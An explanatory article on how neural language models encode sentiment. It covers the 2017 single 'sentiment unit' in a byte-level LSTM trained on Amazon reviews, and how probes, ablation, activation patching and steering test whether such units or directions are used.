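# How language models represent sentiment, from a single unit to a linear direction, and what this shows about emotion

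## Sentiment, units and directions: the ideas needed

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text, phrase or word is. A language model is a neural network that learns, from large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Nobody tells the network which texts are positive, but researchers have found that such networks learn to encode sentiment in a form simple enough to measure and change. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. An affect representation is a pattern inside a model that encodes emotional content, whether or not the model feels anything.

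### Sentiment, valence and named emotions

Automatic sentiment analysis grew out of work on customer reviews around 2002, according to *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020). The usual task is to label a review as positive, negative or neutral, or to predict its star rating. Adding up the sentiment of individual words is not always enough. "Was good" and "was not good" express different sentiments, though "good" is the only emotionally charged word in either. Mohammad's example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off" conveys frustration without any overtly negative words.

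Psychologists use "valence" to mean a dimension of emotion that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Many researchers, including Mohammad, also apply the word to text, but the valence of a text can differ from that of the speaker's emotion. For example, a sentence about a war and its refugees is negative, but a newsreader may say it just to pass on information.

Arousal is a separate dimension, from calm to excited. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) defines both and adds dominance, which runs from submissive to dominant. In human ratings of single words on a scale from 1 to 9, "happiness" and "vacation" have valences of about 8.5, according to *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024). For arousal, "grain", "calm" and "dull" are rated lowest and "sex", "gun" and "insanity" highest. Words with high arousal can evidently have very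 different valences.

LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, place named emotions in this space of pleasantness and arousal. "Excited" is pleasant and highly aroused, "distressed" is unpleasant and highly aroused, and "relaxed" is pleasant and calm. "Sad" is close to pure displeasure. A single positive-to-negative number therefore gives "distressed" and "sad" the same sign and loses most of the difference between them. Word lists have the same problem. In Mohammad's examples, "death" and "shout" are both negative, but "death" is associated with sadness and "shout" with anger. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant. So evidence that a model tracks sentiment does not show that it distinguishes fear from sadness, or joy from calm.

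### Why predicting the next word rewards tracking sentiment

Training adjusts a language model so that it gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. In an invented example, the next word of a review is either "good" or "boring". After a positive opening it is "good" nine times in ten, and after a negative opening one time in ten. If half the reviews are positive, a model with no information about sentiment can do no better than give each word a probability of 50 per cent, and its average loss is one bit. A model that tracks sentiment lowers this to about 0.47 bits. The model is never given the label "positive" in training, but anything in the network that represents it lowers the loss.

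Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They observe that one can classify a film review by comparing the probabilities that a smiling or a frowning emoticon comes next. It works better to append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". Both methods take a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, with positive weights on some words and negative weights on others, so both are linear classifiers. They prove that, for tasks of this kind, if a model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, a linear classifier can use the model's features with an error of order √ε.

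This explains why sentiment should be available at the model's output, but the theorem doesn't determine where in the network sentiment is represented or how many numbers represent it. How much sentiment helps prediction also depends on the training text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained their model on product reviews, where sentiment strongly affects the text that follows. They thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

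### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a text one step at a time and keeps a single state, a list of numbers that holds everything it retains from earlier in the text. At each step it uses the new input to update the state, then predicts what comes next. Radford and colleagues' model reads one byte (roughly one letter) per step, and its state holds 4,096 numbers. Each number is a unit, or neuron. People had been inspecting such units by hand for a couple of years when Radford and colleagues built their model, and Barez and colleagues recall early examples of units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation.

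A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own vector instead of keeping a single running state. This vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a sum. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

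Attention heads move information between tokens. A head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another, and in a model that predicts the next word it can only carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last token, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a review has "loved" near the start and the model must produce a verdict forty tokens later, one or more heads have to carry the sentiment there, either directly or through tokens in between.

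### Units and directions

Suppose a network's state has only two units. The first holds the sentiment *s* of the text and the second holds 0, so the state is (*s*, 0). If we rotate the state space by 45 degrees, the state becomes (*s*/√2, *s*/√2), and both units now carry the sentiment.

The rotation is harmless while the second coordinate is empty, because both numbers are then equal to *s*/√2. Real networks do not leave coordinates empty, so suppose the second one holds an unrelated quantity *t*, such as the length of the review compared with the average. The rotation then turns the state (*s*, *t*) into ((*s* − *t*)/√2, (*s* + *t*)/√2), and each number mixes sentiment with length. If *s* = 2 and *t* = 3, the new state is about (−0.71, 3.54), and someone who looked only at the first unit would mistake a positive review for a negative one.

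The information is all still there. Multiplying each number by 1/√2 and adding the results gives (−0.71 + 3.54)/√2 = 2, which is *s* again. This is a projection onto the direction (1/√2, 1/√2). A direction is a fixed vector of length one, *d*, and the projection of an activation vector *h* onto it is the number *h*·*d*, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A unit is the special case in which *d* has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Saying that one unit holds sentiment is therefore a stronger claim than saying that one direction does, because it adds that the direction coincides with one of the network's own axes.

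Psychologists rotate axes in the same way. LaRowe and colleagues describe two maps of feeling that appear to conflict. One has axes for valence and arousal, and the other has axes from sluggish to excited and from relaxed to distressed. The second map is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so plain happiness lies on the valence axis of the first but between the axes of the second. Researchers who overlooked this rotation have caused much confusion.

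The structure of transformers gives a principled reason to look for directions. Every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model with the same behaviour but different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They made a small change to the normalisation step of a model with 200 million parameters, then applied the rotation, and the loss hardly changed. If the axes are arbitrary, a typical feature should contribute about 1/√*n* of its size to each of *n* coordinates. For that model's 1,280 coordinates, that is less than 3 per cent, which would make the feature hard to spot by inspecting units one by one.

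The axes are not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why a few coordinates in trained transformers take values up to twenty times larger than any other. They suspect the cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. But models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, which suggests that the pattern is a side effect of training and not necessary for good performance. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared small transformers from separate training runs and found that they compute the same function in coordinates that differ by something close to a random rotation. One matrix per pair of models was enough to map directions from one to the other.

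In recurrent networks of the 2017 type, by contrast, gates in the update rule act on each unit separately. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may make the network more likely to line up what it stores with single units.

### Three questions about a representation

Say that someone finds a direction along which positive and negative reviews separate, a sentiment direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, call the projection of a token's residual stream onto it the sentiment activation. It is tempting to conclude that the model's "sense" of sentiment has been located, but that runs together three questions:

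- Can an observer read sentiment from the activations?
- Does the model use it in producing its output?
- Does the model store it nowhere else?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Networks carry a lot of information that does not affect their output, and a direction that the model does use may be one of several that carry the same information.

### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

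**Linear probes** test whether sentiment can be read from a model's activations. A researcher collects the activations *h* as the model processes labelled texts, then fits weights *w* so that *w*·*h* is high for positive texts and low for negative ones. Scaled to length one, *w* is a candidate for the sentiment direction. A probe's score should be compared with a baseline, because probes can extract a fair amount even from networks with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes this point and also cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the model's task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the model.

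**Ablation** is one such intervention. It replaces part of an activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. One can ablate a unit, a head, or only the component along a direction *d*. Setting that component to zero means replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*. In the two-number example, this removes *s* and leaves *t* unchanged, whereas setting the first unit to zero changes both readings, from 2 and 3 to 2.5 and 2.5. A drop in performance indicates that the model was using what was removed, provided that removing a random direction does not cause a comparable drop.

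Ablation can also help show whether the information exists elsewhere in the model. If accuracy falls to chance, the model had no other copy it could use for that task, but if accuracy falls only partway, something else probably carries the rest of the information. Training a new probe on what remains after the ablation can also detect a copy that the model doesn't use.

**Activation patching** swaps activations between texts instead of deleting them. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure for non-experts, which takes two prompts and three runs. For sentiment, the prompts might be "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on both, saves the activations from the "great" run, then reruns the "terrible" prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output becomes more positive, that activation carries information the model uses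 to distinguish the two prompts. Because the prompts match in grammar, topic and length, this test is much more specific than ablation. Directional patching is more specific still, because it swaps only the activation's component along one direction.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish copying that restores a behaviour, which shows that the patched part is sufficient, from copying that breaks it, which shows that the part is necessary. If two heads both carry the sentiment and either is enough, spoiling one changes nothing because the other still works. Some heads become active only after another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A small effect from a patch or an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role.

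**Steering** means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, *h* + *αd*, and checking whether the output text changes. Radford and colleagues did something similar when they held one unit at −1 or 1 throughout generation and got negative or positive reviews. Successful steering shows that the direction can change the output. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction when processing ordinary text, because a large *α* can produce activations that no real text would.

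All these interventions need a measure of the output. A common choice is the **logit difference**, which is the model's score (logit) for positive next words, such as "great", minus its score for negative ones, such as "terrible". Tigges and colleagues average it over sets of such words. It registers small shifts that leave the top-ranked word unchanged, which accuracy would miss. Changes in probability are harder to compare, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can add one percentage point or forty, depending on the word's initial probability. But the logit difference can mislead when a patch damages the model, which pushes its predictions towards uniform. If the model had strongly favoured "terrible", the logit difference then rises as though the patch had supplied positive sentiment. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the individual words as well.

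## The sentiment unit found in a review model in 2017

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found the sentiment unit while investigating why networks trained on unlabelled text gave disappointing results when reused to classify sentences. Researchers had trained one well-known network on books, to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence, and then tested it on tasks such as judging reviews of consumer goods. Radford and colleagues suspected that books were the wrong training text and that the networks were too small, so they trained a large network on reviews and tested it on the sentiment of reviews.

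They also chose a very low-level training task, predicting the next byte. A network that reads bytes has to learn to spell before it can learn much about words, and they were unsure whether such training would produce anything as abstract as sentiment.

### The data and the network

The training text was more than 82 million Amazon product reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, with duplicates removed. It totals over 38 billion bytes, or about 460 per review.

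The network is a multiplicative LSTM, a design from Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*. An LSTM ("long short-term memory") is a recurrent network that keeps two vectors. The cell state *c* is its memory, and the hidden state *h* is the part of that memory it uses at the current step to predict what comes next. Each of the network's 4,096 units has one value in *c* and one in *h*. If *x*ₜ stands for the byte at step *t*, the update goes as follows:

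1. *m*ₜ = (*A* *x*ₜ) ⊙ (*B* *h*ₜ₋₁)
2. *i*ₜ, *f*ₜ and *o*ₜ are each σ(*C* *x*ₜ + *D* *m*ₜ), with a separate *C* and *D* for each
3. *g*ₜ = tanh(*E* *x*ₜ + *F* *m*ₜ)
4. *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ
5. *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ)

The capital letters are matrices that the network learns. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

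Line 4 computes the memory. The vector *g* is the proposed new content. The "input gate" *i* sets how much of it to write, and the "forget gate" *f* sets how much of the old value to keep. Every unit has its own gate values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit's value is 0.8 after a favourable opening. While the network reads "the box came on Tuesday", a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 keep the value at about 0.8. If the next word is "horrendous", with *f* = 0.5, *i* = 0.9 and *g* = −1, the value becomes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.5. The "output gate" *o* in line 5 sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, so a unit can store a value for later without affecting the hidden state now.

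Line 1 makes the network multiplicative. An ordinary LSTM adds the effect of the new byte to the effect of the previous state. In the multiplicative network, the byte first rescales the previous state, so in effect every possible byte has its own transition matrix. This lets the letter "t" more easily change the state one way after "no" and another way after "grea". Krause and colleagues argued that this helps a network recover after an unexpected character. They compared the multiplicative network with a two-layer LSTM on a dataset of mostly English text and mark-up. Both did about equally badly on the most surprising characters, but on the character right after one, the multiplicative network's average loss was 2.26 bits, compared with 2.48 for the two-layer LSTM.

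The matrices *B* and *F* and the three versions of *D* each have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 84 million weights in all, so the network has roughly one weight per review. Radford and colleagues trained it in a single pass over the data, which took a month on four graphics processors. The trained network scored 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to giving the correct next byte a probability of about 46 per cent (a geometric average). A uniform guess among 256 bytes would score 8 bits.

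The network was trained on windows of 256 bytes, a little over half the length of an average review, and the error signal could not reach back past the start of a window. But the network carried its state from one window to the next, so it could retain information for more than 256 bytes.

### Classifying texts with the trained network

To classify texts, Radford and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed. They set the state to zero, ran the network over a text, took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte and applied tanh to them. They then fitted a logistic regression to labelled examples, which computes the probability that a text is positive as σ(*θ*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the list of 4,096 values and *θ* holds one weight per unit. This is a linear probe, and only *θ* and *b* depend on the labels.

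The main test was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews built to test how well models combine the meanings of phrases. The probe correctly classified 91.8 per cent of the sentences as positive or negative. The previous best was 90.2 per cent, from an ensemble of 30 models. The treebank also has labels for the phrases within each sentence, but Radford and colleagues used only the 6,920 labels for whole sentences.

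*Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the OpenAI post that announced the work, reports that 11 labelled sentences were enough to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the ensemble. Eleven sentences contain only a tiny fraction of the words and phrases people use to praise or criticise a film. They can be used to identify which part of the state differs between positive and negative text, but the network must already have learned to separate the two.

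Results on other datasets were more mixed:

| Test | Texts | Review network | Best system compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | sentences from film reviews | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| MR | sentences from film reviews | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| CR | sentences from product reviews | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| IMDB | whole film reviews | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Yelp | whole reviews of businesses | 95.22% | 95.64% |
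| SUBJ | subjective or objective sentences | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| MPQA | positive or negative opinions | 88.5% | 93.3% |

The network did best on single sentences from reviews. Radford and colleagues note that the CR sentences come from Amazon and almost certainly overlap with the training text. This may have helped the network on CR, although it never saw the labels. The network scored 52.9 per cent, against a previous best of 53.6, on a harder version of the treebank task with five grades from very negative to very positive. Radford and colleagues found this confusing because the network had beaten the previous best on the two-way task.

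Yelp was the largest test, with 598,000 reviews. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and multiplying the number of labels by ten thousand added little more than one percentage point. A linear classifier that counted the 500,000 most frequent word sequences did slightly better. Radford and colleagues give several reasons for this "capacity ceiling". Yelp reviewers write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which hardly matter in product reviews. The reviews are also long, and a byte-level network's output tends to reflect mostly the last few sentences. Finally, a linear classifier on fixed features eventually stops improving, whereas a model trained for the task can keep adjusting its features. A classifier that relied mainly on one number would also plateau early, because finding a good threshold takes only a few examples.

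The network often did worse than other systems on text that wasn't reviews. One task was to judge how closely two sentences are related in meaning, using descriptions of images and videos such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The network's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.86 for the network trained on books and 0.87 for the best system in the comparison. This fits Radford and colleagues' suspicion about training text, since the network trained on books did better here despite doing worse on reviews.

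### How the L1 penalty exposed the unit

Radford and colleagues found the unit because they had changed how their classifier penalised large weights. A logistic regression with 4,096 weights and few labels can easily fit chance patterns in the examples, so one usually maximises the log-likelihood of the labels minus *α* times a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. Earlier work on such features had used L2, but they switched to L1 because it did better with very few labels. The resulting classifier used surprisingly few units. When they examined how much each unit contributed on various datasets, they found one that corresponded directly to sentiment.

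They also published the network's weights, so others could examine the same unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, plotted the weights of classifiers fitted to the treebank and confirmed that one unit strongly predicted sentiment. They found the same in a network they had trained themselves, though its unit had the opposite sign. The sign doesn't matter, because the network can use a unit that is high for negative text as easily as one that is high for positive text.

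An L1 penalty tends to expose such a unit because it sets many weights to exactly zero. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01*α* to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero unless the unit improves the fit by more than that. With L2, the same step adds only 0.0001*α*, so nearly every unit that helps even slightly gets some weight.

L1 also favours information that lies in a single coordinate. Suppose one unit holds the sentiment *s* and the classifier needs a score of 2*s*. It can use a single weight of 2, which has an L1 penalty of 2 and an L2 penalty of 4. If we rotate the state so that four units each hold *s*/2, the classifier needs four weights of 1. The L1 penalty doubles to 4, while the L2 penalty stays at 4. If all 4,096 units shared the sentiment equally, the L1 penalty would be 64 times as large as for a single unit, and the L2 penalty would still be 4.

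Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that with L1, the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With L2, or any other method whose results do not change when the data are rotated, it can grow in proportion to the number of features, even if a threshold on a single feature gives every label correctly. Going from 1,000 features to 4,000 would then quadruple the labels needed, whereas the logarithm rises by only a fifth. In one of Ng's simulations, with 100 training examples and one relevant feature among up to 1,000, the error with L1 stayed very low, while the error with L2 quickly approached 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

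L1's success with a handful of labels is therefore evidence that a few units are enough to classify sentiment. The sparse weights alone are weaker evidence, because if several units held nearly the same information, an L1 classifier would tend to put most of the weight on one of them and little or none on the others.

### One unit compared with all 4,096

Radford and colleagues then tested the unit by itself on the IMDB film reviews. They replaced the classifier with a single threshold, counting a review as positive if the unit's final value was above it and negative otherwise. This classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, slightly more than a strong supervised system based on word sequences (91.87 per cent). Using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy only to 92.88 per cent.

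The unit's final values on these reviews form two clearly separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Values distributed this way are better suited to separating two classes than five, which may partly explain the weaker result on the five-way task, although the classifier in that task could also use the other units.

The small gap of 0.58 points shows that the other units add little to the sentiment unit, but not how well they would do without it. Radford and colleagues took the gap to suggest that almost all the sentiment information in the network is in this one unit, which does not follow. If a second unit held an exact copy of the first, adding it to the classifier would not improve accuracy, yet the network would have the information in two places. Finding out how well the other units do alone requires deleting the sentiment unit or comparing it with random groups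 of other units, and later researchers did both.

They also plotted the unit's value byte by byte for six reviews, drawn at random from 100 they had selected for high contrast. The value shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and it also changes at the ends of phrases and sentences. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it falls after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment. A running total of word scores would not change there. The unit seems to track the sentiment of the current passage more than that of the whole review, which fits the weaker results on long texts.

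In a later version of the paper, Radford and colleagues trained a second network with the same settings, except for how they parameterised the weights. Its best single unit, chosen using validation data, scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB, which suggests that the first sentiment unit was not an accident of one training run. The amount of training text appears to matter more. In a bachelor's project, Denk (2018) trained similar networks and found that no sentiment unit developed from 0.2 million reviews. Accuracy rose with more training data and as the number of units increased from 1,024 to 2,048 to 4,096.

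### Generating reviews with the unit held fixed

Radford and colleagues tested whether the unit affects what the network writes by having the network generate reviews. A program draws one byte from the network's predicted distribution, feeds it back in, and repeats this until the review is complete. They held the unit at 1 or at −1 at every step and let the rest of the network run as usual.

The unit's hidden value contributes directly to the prediction of the next byte. It also enters *m* at the next step, where it affects the gates and the new content of all the other units.

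Radford and colleagues show five random samples for each setting of the unit. With the unit set to 1, the reviews are favourable. One begins "Best hammock ever!" and praises how the hammock looks. The topic drifts more than the sentiment. One sample starts with how some weapons look, recommends them to role-players and ends with a "must watch" recommendation for men who love chess. With the unit set to −1, one review calls a package that arrived blank "A waste of time and money", and another ends "Very disappointed".

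The negative samples are more mixed than the positive ones. All five contain something negative, but three begin with praise. In one, "Great little item" comes just before a complaint that it is hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that this mix may reflect the training data, which contain more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Everything in the network except the fixed unit still reflects that imbalance. Another possible explanation, which they do not discuss, is that real customers often include some praise in a negative review, and a good model of reviews would do the same.

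The experiment shows that changing one number can change the sentiment of what the network writes, but ten printed samples do not show how reliably it does so. Radford and colleagues do not report what share of the generated reviews had the intended sentiment, or what happens when some other unit is held fixed. The value they fixed is also extreme. They describe it as a hidden state, although they read the unit from its cell state when classifying. By line 5 above, a hidden value is a number below 1 multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so ordinary text can bring it close to 1 or −1 but never all the way, and would be unlikely to keep it there for every byte of a review.

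### Why sentiment might settle in one unit

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that its researchers were "very surprised" to find an interpretable feature, and believed the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their network represented sentiment so cleanly, and offered two conjectures that they did not test.

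One possible explanation is that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review. The generation experiment fits this, since changing the unit changes the predictions. But this doesn't explain why a single unit represents sentiment, which would be just as useful for prediction if it were spread across a hundred units.

Earlier networks had also stored information in single units. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs character by character on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. One unit tracked the length of the line, starting high and falling slowly with each character until the next line began. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose as code became more deeply indented. Some units could hold a value for a very long time because their forget gates were almost always above 0.9.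 The quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although the error signal in training reached back only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units first develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones. A sentiment unit that lasts beyond the 256-byte training window could have developed the same way.

Radford and colleagues regard their unit as a scaled-up example of the same phenomenon. But sentiment is considerably harder to track than quotations, which open or close with a single character, because it can depend on any of thousands of words and on how they combine.

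They also cite word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that many systems use to represent words. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained classifiers on vectors of 50 numbers for eight tasks, including recognising a word's sentiment. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much worse the classifier did. The classifiers depended on some coordinates far more than on others.

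This is a weaker precedent than it appears. In one of the two sets of word vectors, a single coordinate dominated almost every task, and it tracked how common a word is. When Li and colleagues removed that coordinate and the next most dominant one and retrained the classifier, sentiment accuracy went from 85.7 to 86.0 per cent. Classifiers trained on the same word vectors with dropout, which randomly switches coordinates off, relied on more coordinates. How concentrated the information appears therefore depends partly on how one trains the classifier, including the choice of an L1 penalty.

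Radford and colleagues' other conjecture does concern single units. The LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may favour storing a quantity in a single unit. Suppose the network has to keep the sentiment *s* of a review but reset another quantity *t*, such as the number of words so far in the sentence, at every full stop. If the state is (*s*, *t*), with one quantity in each unit, a forget gate of 1 keeps *s* and a forget gate of 0 erases *t*, leaving (*s*, 0).

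Suppose the state is rotated by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example. With *s* = 2 and *t* = 3, the two units hold about −0.71 and 3.54. Resetting *t* to zero while keeping *s* would require both units to become about 1.41. A forget gate can't do that to the first unit, because multiplying −0.71 by a number between 0 and 1 never gives a positive result. The network could add the missing amount through *i* ⊙ *g*, but it would have to compute the right correction every time, so keeping *s* in its own unit is simpler.

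This makes the conjecture reasonable, but confirming it would take an experiment, such as training a network without such gates on the same reviews. The second network doesn't test the conjecture, because it had the same kind of gates as the first. Transformers have no gates of this kind on the residual stream, and researchers later found sentiment there along a direction instead of in a single unit. This fits the conjecture, but transformers also differ from the 2017 network in many other ways, including the text they learn from.

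## Tests of the sentiment unit, 2018 to 2020

Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA were among the first outside OpenAI to train the review network again. On their code page, *sentiment discovery*, they list reproducing the 2017 paper as one of the project's original aims. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) used the same design, number of units (4,096) and Amazon reviews. A single pass over the data, which had taken OpenAI a month, took the NVIDIA team 18 hours on eight graphics processors. With 128 processors, they made three passes in about four hours. In the runs that trained well, a classifier on all the units scored about 90 to 91.5 per cent on the treebank, close to the original 91.8.

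Some runs trained badly because the learning rate was too high. One of these networks scored 1.28 bits per byte and classified 79 per cent of the treebank sentences correctly, and another scored 1.48 bits and classified 65 per cent correctly. A network with 8,192 units scored 1.04 bits and classified 93.8 per cent correctly. The networks that predicted text better (fewer bits per byte) also classified sentiment more accurately, as one would expect if networks represent sentiment because it helps to predict the text.

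OpenAI, NVIDIA and the software company Kira Systems each found a strongly predictive sentiment unit in separate training runs, though all three used the same model design and the same kind of text. Donnelly and Roegiest, of Kira Systems, report that their unit and NVIDIA's had the opposite sign to OpenAI's.

### Deleting the unit from the classifier

Radford and colleagues had compared the sentiment unit with the full set of 4,096 units, but not with the 4,095 that remain when it is removed. Donnelly and Roegiest made that comparison using OpenAI's published weights. They ran the network over four datasets, saved its final cell values, and trained separate classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

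| Units given to the classifier | Treebank | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit never lowered the score by more than 0.66 points. Using it alone lowered the score by about three points on the short texts and less than one on IMDB. The unit summarizes sentiment very well, especially in long reviews, but the network clearly holds most of the same information elsewhere. This contradicts Radford and colleagues' suggestion that one unit holds almost all of it.

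Donnelly and Roegiest even suggest that the unit can hinder classification, because accuracy on the treebank rose without it. The rise of 0.11 points, or about two more sentences classified correctly, is too small to support the claim. They also deleted each of the other units in turn, retraining each time. Accuracy was highest, at 92.15 per cent, after they deleted a unit that was barely better than chance by itself. Among 4,096 attempts, a few will gain several sentences by luck, and deleting many such units together did not substantially improve accuracy.

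They then trained 1,000 classifiers for the treebank, each on 100 units picked at random. Most scored higher than the sentiment unit, whose 88.52 per cent was in the lower tail of the scores. If the units were drawn from all 4,096, only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain why most sets scored higher.

But a hundred units have an advantage over one, even if each is weak. Suppose that each classified only 55 per cent of sentences correctly by itself, that their errors were independent, and that each unit's values followed a bell curve for each class. The hundred together would classify about 90 per cent correctly, because most of the errors would cancel. Real units' errors are not independent, but the example shows that the hundred could outperform the sentiment unit even if none of them resembled it. Donnelly and Roegiest also made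 the fairer comparison of one unit against one, and found that many units predicted sentiment poorly but some rivalled the sentiment unit.

Those other units may depend on the sentiment unit for their information. Donnelly and Roegiest removed that unit from the classifier's input only after the network had processed the text, so it could still influence all the others during processing. Testing whether the others track sentiment independently would require holding the unit at zero while the network processes the text, then training a classifier.

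### Whether the network uses the unit

Retraining a classifier after deleting the sentiment unit shows where sentiment information is still available, but not which information the language model uses to generate text. The new classifier can shift its weight to other units, while the language model's output layer keeps the weights it learned with the sentiment unit present. If those weights depend on the unit, removing it will make the model's predictions worse, even if many other units carry the same information.

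The 2017 generation test, which steered the network's output through the unit, also doesn't show that the network relies on the unit in ordinary use. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) makes the same point about steering in newer models. A more direct test is to ablate the unit while the network reads ordinary reviews, without retraining, and measure how much worse it predicts the next byte.

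In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind for grammatical number. Their network, trained on Wikipedia, had two layers of 650 units. They set one unit at a time to zero and checked whether the network still preferred the right verb form. In sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the intact network chose correctly 92 per cent of the time. With one particular unit set to zero, this fell to 48 per cent, about the level of guessing. The network relied on a different unit for singular subjects.

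Yet a linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the remaining units for several words, just as Donnelly and Roegiest found sentiment outside the sentiment unit. The two number units were still necessary when a sentence had a second noun, because the remaining units switched to the number of the latest noun as soon as "car" appeared. In easy sentences with no second noun, deleting either unit made little difference. Whether other units can replace a deleted one therefore depends on the task, and the sentiment unit could be dispensable for labelling a review but important for continuing one.

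Zeroing can also miss an effect that other changes to the same units reveal. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) studied a multilingual transformer whose word vectors have 768 coordinates. It selected the 50 coordinates that differ most between masculine and feminine words in Spanish. Setting them to zero changed 1 per cent of the model's word predictions. Shifting them towards the values typical of the other gender made 49 per cent of predictions wrong, and in 37 per cent of all cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. The shifts were large, up to eight times the average difference between the genders, so this result too shows how sensitive the model is to these coordinates more than how it ordinarily uses them.

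*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) later tested sentiment inside running transformer models. Removing the sentiment directions cut accuracy to 62 per cent.

### One word at the end of a review

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested whether their classifier gave too much weight to how a text ends, because they, like Radford and colleagues, had used the network's state after the last byte as its input. They appended "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the test texts without changing the labels, and compared classifiers that received the final state, the average of the states over the whole text, or both.

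| State used | Treebank, unchanged | with "Wonderful" | with "Terrible" | IMDB, unchanged | with ten positive words | with ten negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 91.76% | 52.17% | 72.16% | 92.28% | 50.30% | 53.17% |
| Average | 88.03% | 89.13% | 89.02% | 92.82% | 89.73% | 92.68% |
| Both | 91.76% | 53.93% | 73.31% | 93.86% | 61.25% | 81.29% |

When "Wonderful" was added to the end of each sentence, the final-state classifier did little better than chance on the treebank, presumably because it labeled almost every sentence positive. The classifier that used averaged states lost little accuracy. In a sentence of 100 bytes, an extra word of ten bytes makes up only about a tenth of the average.

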